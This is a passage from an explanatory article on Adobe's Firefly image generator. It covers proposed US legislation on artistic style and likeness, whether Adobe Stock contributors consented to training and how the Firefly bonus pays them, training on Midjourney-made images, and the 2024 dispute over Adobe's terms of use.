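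Rao argued that Firefly posed little risk because its training set made impersonation less likely, whereas intentional misuse was a real concern with "other tools out there that are primarily trained off the web." Meyer took this to mean that the law would mainly target those tools, but under Rao's proposal the defendants would be the people who misused them. The companies that had trained on the web would face little more legal risk than Adobe, though their customers would have a new reason to prefer Firefly. The proposal would also give artists a new right to license, and Adobe was already testing a service through which they could sell the use of their styles.

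There is a reasonable case for suing the user, because the same image generator can produce a forgery or an original birthday card, depending on the prompt. But suing users one at a time will often be impractical. The Copyright Office pointed out that people who spread unauthorized digital copies may be anonymous or unreachable. The model's maker is easier to find and can prevent many imitations at once, as OpenAI tried to do when it designed its DALL-E 3 image generator to refuse requests for the style of a living artist. The CREATOR Act gives companies almost no incentive to add such a filter, because they are not liable if they leave it out.

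Rothman predicted in 2023 that potential defendants might gain more than plaintiffs from a federal law that overrode state laws and had clear exemptions. The CREATOR Act overrides state claims only where they cover the same stylistic impersonation, and it leaves state publicity rights in place. Even so, Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal framework would be easier to follow than differing state laws. According to Net Influencer, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose board Rao once chaired, and the Graphic Artists Guild both issued statements of support. The Guild's support suggests that at least some artists consider a claim against imitators worth having even if it does not reach the toolmakers.

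### Where the bills stand

After Rao left, Adobe sought protection for likeness and style through separate bills. In December 2024, it welcomed Representative Darrell Issa's Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA), which dealt with commercial misuse of an artist's likeness and voice (Adobe, 2024). Adobe continued to ask for a broader right that would cover style.

Likeness protection has made more progress in Congress. The NO FAKES Act would protect people against unauthorized AI copies of their face, voice or performance, but does not explicitly cover visual style. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still debating it in late November, when the head of the talent agency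 CAA called for its passage.

Van Duyne introduced the CREATOR Act on June 2, 2026, with Clarke and Representative Valerie Foushee, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee. Representatives Ro Khanna and Burgess Owens became cosponsors three weeks later, which gave the bill two Republican and three Democratic backers. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no roll call votes on it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

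## Did the artists behind Firefly consent, and were they paid fairly?

Rao's proposed right against imitation would not restrict training, but he offered Firefly as evidence that a company could also treat artists well when training a model. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Klobuchar asked whether a developer could build a sophisticated model without using copyrighted work that its owners had not agreed to share. "We have done it," Rao replied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

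Few large companies could have given that answer. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry site, contrasts Adobe with OpenAI and others that had called it "impossible" to train AI without copyrighted material from the internet. In *Adobe general counsel Dana Rao on AI, copyright*, an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge, Rao said Adobe had asked its researchers to build a competitive model without using data from the web. Having less data made the job harder, but Rao thought the second version of Firefly was better than its rivals. He said Adobe was also "sidestepping the whole copyright issue," so no court ruling could force it to withdraw the product.

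Another reason Rao gave Patel was that Adobe's customers included artists who worried about "people training on their content without their permission." Many of the photographers and illustrators who supply Adobe Stock have the same complaint about Firefly.

### What the contributors had agreed to

In mid-2023, three contributors to Adobe's stock library told VentureBeat that Adobe had trained Firefly on their pictures without notifying them or asking for their consent. Dean Samed, a British digital artist with more than 2,000 images in the library, could not recall any notice. Eric Urquhart, who paints backgrounds for an animation studio, had several thousand images there and had been contributing since 2012, first through Fotolia, which Adobe later bought. "Back then, no one was thinking about AI," he said. Rob Dobi had spent 20 years photographing abandoned buildings and had just seen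 someone show off Firefly pictures that could pass for his own.

When Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Adobe made an AI image generator* that he was sure Adobe had the license but would not be surprised to hear complaints from artists who had never anticipated this use of the license.

Under the March 1, 2022 version of Adobe's contributor agreement, contributors grant Adobe a "non-exclusive, worldwide, perpetual, fully-paid, and royalty-free license" to use, reproduce and modify their work for a list of purposes that includes "developing new features and services." Adobe maintains that its terms allow it to train Firefly.

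Most of the lawyers VentureBeat consulted expected the artists to struggle in court. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex said that Adobe's terms tend to be very broad and that people don't read them. Bradford Newman of the law firm Baker McKenzie found the artists' argument unpersuasive, though he had not read the agreement. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer who had not read it either, was less certain. Courts have reached different answers in similar disputes over whether old contracts covered DVDs and streaming, depending on how broad the wording was and how much time had passed.

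The other purposes on the list are operating the website and marketing, licensing, archiving and protecting the pictures. The artists can argue that, in this context, a "new feature" sounds more like a better search tool than a product that lets customers avoid buying the picture. But "services" is a broad word, and Adobe probably has the stronger legal case.

Adobe's case on informed consent is much weaker. People give informed consent when they know roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Urquhart could not have known about Firefly in 2012, and contributors could not refuse in 2023 while keeping their existing pictures on sale. Samed accepted that Adobe might be within its legal rights but still did not think the training was "either ethical or fair." A photographer who uploads pictures today is in a better position because Adobe now says openly that it trains on them, but she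 still cannot sell through Adobe Stock without accepting the training.

Adobe could have asked contributors for consent because it already had an account for each of them, whereas a company that scrapes the web may not know who made a picture. Adobe also bought some training material openly. According to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted as The Star's *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), Adobe offered to pay contributors for large batches of photos, of bananas or flags for example, specifically for AI training, so anyone who accepted knew how the photos would be used.

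Adobe told contributors in 2023 that they could not opt out their existing work but that it was "continuing to explore the possibility," Creative Bloq reported. More than three years later, Adobe's (2026) contributor FAQ, updated in September, still offers no opt-out. When a contributor complained on Adobe's user forum, in *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025), one of the forum's designated experts replied that people could opt out by deleting their pictures. That would end their income from those pictures, and Dobi doubted it would accomplish anything once Adobe had trained the model.

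After the hearing, Senator Tillis asked Rao in writing to explain Adobe's "opt-in approach" to training data. Rao replied that Adobe had used licensed images to support creators and reduce legal risk, but he did not correct the senator's description. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, had already told the same subcommittee that stock contributors had not been able to opt in, opt out or negotiate their pay.

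### How the Firefly bonus works

Contributors normally earn a commission, which Creative Bloq put at 33% in 2023, when a customer licenses a picture. Adobe pays a separate "Firefly bonus" for the use of their work in training. It paid the first bonus in September 2023, when it released Firefly commercially, and the fourth on September 17, 2026.

Adobe based the 2026 bonus on how many photos, videos, vector graphics, illustrations and AI-generated images it had considered for training between June 3, 2025 and June 2, 2026, and on how many licenses those items sold in that period. In its FAQ, Adobe does not explain how it turns the two counts into dollars, and it gives no rates or totals. It says that it pays the bonus at its own discretion and cannot share details of future payments. Contributors can see their own amounts in their accounts. For three months, Adobe lets recipients withdraw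 as little as $1 instead of the usual $25, which suggests that some bonuses are small.

The formula is flawed because any licenses a photographer loses to Firefly also reduce the bonus meant to compensate her for Firefly. The people who complained to VentureBeat said customers were using Firefly to generate pictures they would once have bought.

The 2024 bonus also excluded older photos and illustrations. Adobe counted only those it had approved in the year to June 2, 2024, although it counted videos from any year (Adobe, 2024). A photographer who had 5,000 pictures approved before that period and none during it would have received nothing for them in that round.

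A payment for each use would be closer to an ordinary license. Digiday's *AI Briefing* reports that Bria AI, a startup backed by Getty Images, announced a plan in September 2023 to pay creators when its system generates images using data from their work. Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) describes the bonus as a share of Firefly's revenue, but Adobe's rules do not list revenue among the factors. Contributors are therefore not promised a share if Firefly's sales grow.

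Rao acknowledged to Tillis that the question of pay was unsettled. An outsider can't tell whether Adobe pays too little without knowing the size of the bonuses or what Firefly earns. The process is easier to criticize, because Adobe used the pictures first and then set the price by itself.

### AI pictures in the stock library

Contributors also compete with AI images within Adobe Stock, which formally began accepting them in late 2022. By April 2024, about 57 million images, or 14% of the library, were labeled as AI-generated, according to The Star. In 2023, Samed called the marketplace "completely flooded", and Dobi said his photos were selling less well. The contributor who complained on Adobe's forum in February 2025 counted nearly 162 million AI images among 197 million illustrations, or 82%. This is one user's count of one category, but it suggests that illustrators faced far more of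 this competition than one would expect from the library-wide figure.

When Adobe responded to the concerns in September 2024, it had tripled its moderation team and reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items. It banned titles implying that an AI picture showed a newsworthy event, introduced software to detect artists' names, and added a button for reporting problems. Some of these changes followed criticism over AI images sold as in the "style of Ansel Adams," according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to Creators* (2024).

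These steps could help an artist whose name appears on someone else's imitation, but they do little to reduce the number of AI pictures. Even if all 100,000 items had been AI-generated and Adobe had removed every one, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the AI images in the library that April.

Adobe also said that contributors' earnings were at an all-time high. It credited growth in new contributors, submissions and licenses, so the record appears to be for their combined earnings. That total can rise while a photographer like Dobi earns less, because more people are sharing it.

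### The Midjourney images

Adobe trained Firefly on some of these AI pictures, and Rao's descriptions of the training data changed over the summer of 2023. In his written testimony for the July hearing, Rao said Adobe had trained the first model "only on licensed images from our own Adobe Stock photography collection." He said Adobe might later add openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired. In his spoken statement that day, he listed all three sources as if Adobe had already used them, then told Senator Coons that Adobe Stock was the only source for the version online.

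In September, he added a fourth source, "moderated generative AI content." The phrase appeared in the blog post that Meyer quoted on September 12, the day before Firefly's commercial release, and again a week later in an article by Rao for the Business Software Alliance. He did not say where the AI content came from.

Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images that contributors had made with other companies' generators, including Midjourney, and then uploaded. Adobe said these were about 5% of the training images. Midjourney itself was trained on images scraped from the internet, the practice Adobe said it was avoiding.

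Adobe's staff had been more open on Discord, a chat service, than the company was in its marketing. In June 2023, Raúl Cerón, who worked with stock contributors, wrote that Firefly's commercial version would have a new training database, "leaving Gen AI content out of it." Adobe had reversed that plan by September, when his colleague Mat Hayward told contributors that AI content "enhances our dataset training model" and that the company had decided to include it. Employees told Bloomberg that colleagues had disagreed about training on AI content since Firefly's early days, and that some had suggested phasing it out.

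An Adobe spokesperson told Bloomberg that every stock submission goes through "a rigorous moderation process" to exclude trademarks, recognizable characters and references to artists' names. That process may have missed some artists' names. Creative Bloq reproduced a social media post claiming that many of the AI images used for training still carried artists' names from the original prompts, including those of artists who were suing Stability AI.

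Although moderation can keep a logo or a cartoon character out of Firefly, it cannot obtain consent from the artists whose work trained Midjourney. Those artists had no contract with Adobe covering that use and got no bonus for it. Brian Penny, who had uploaded thousands of AI images made mostly with Midjourney, did get a bonus. He was surprised, thought Adobe was wrong to train on such images, and said the company needed to be more transparent.

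Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that the AI images made Firefly less safe for commercial use. She also said Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it did not mislead consumers. But she thought the practice undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. The AI news site The Decoder considered Adobe technically correct about using its own stock library but not fully transparent.

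That seems a fair judgment of Rao's statements too. A Midjourney picture that a contributor has licensed to Adobe is a licensed Adobe Stock image, but few senators would have guessed that a "photography collection" included AI images. Rao had told Tillis that disclosure rules should require an "accurate characterization of the types of data" in a training set. His September wording came closer to that standard than his July testimony. In his interview with Patel that December, he again described the training data as Adobe Stock and other licensed work, without mentioning AI images.

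### The "Do Not Train" tag

For artists outside Adobe Stock, Rao's answer was the "Do Not Train" tag. He told Coons that Adobe was discussing it with other developers, including Stability AI.

Ortiz objected to making artists tag their work at all. In her written answers to the senators, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023), she pointed out that American copyright law has dropped most of the formalities it once required of authors. Someone who wants to use a picture has to find the artist and ask. At the hearing, she proposed that developers start with public domain works and license anything more.

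Under an opt-out system, a developer may use an illustrator's work unless she opts out, even if she has never heard of the tag or a platform deleted hers with the metadata. Requiring developers to get her permission first would protect her in both cases. Ortiz told the senators that a picture's influence cannot be removed from a trained model, so a tag added later would help only with future models. Ben Brooks of Stability AI described a similar limit. His company took account of opt-out requests when it trained new models from scratch, but a model that it had only adjusted might still reflect the earlier data.

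Firefly weakens Rao's best argument against requiring permission, which is that AI needs data. Rao told Senator Alex Padilla that Adobe had reduced bias in its smaller dataset by testing the model with hundreds of prompts, and that a developer could then add more varied data or filter the results. Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music thought permission was practical even on a large scale, since digital music services already take in millions of licensed songs every week. Illustrators would be harder to organize because so many work alone, though Adobe Stock had already brought thousands under one contract.

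The tag would not have helped those contributors. An illustrator could tag a picture on her own website to ask Stability not to use it, but if she sold the same picture through Adobe Stock, she could not withhold it from Firefly. Stability had scraped its dataset from the web without licensing the pictures, but it offered artists an opt-out that Adobe did not. Brooks told the senators that Stability had received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and was applying them to its next models.

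### The 2024 dispute over Adobe's terms

Adobe's other customers got a firmer promise after a dispute in June 2024. Adobe had changed its general terms of use that February, but most people noticed only when a pop-up required them to accept the changes to keep using their software. According to Thacker (2024), the pop-up drew attention to Adobe's access to customers' files without explaining how or why the company used that access. Many customers concluded that Adobe was claiming their work to train AI.

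Rao helped lead the response. In a blog post quoted in PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024), he and Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, wrote that the reaction had made the company "reflect on the language we use in our Terms." A day later, Rao promised that new terms would state specifically that Adobe does not train Firefly on customers' cloud files. *Adobe Responds to AI Fears With Plans for Updated Legal Terms* (Coyer and Soni, 2024) quotes him as saying that "the legal terms have to evolve, too."

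Adobe published the new terms on June 18. Belsky told Axios that the company still needed access to customers' files for purposes such as creating thumbnails and keeping child sexual abuse material off its servers. The promise not to train AI did not cover pictures in Adobe Stock, which Adobe continued to use for Firefly.
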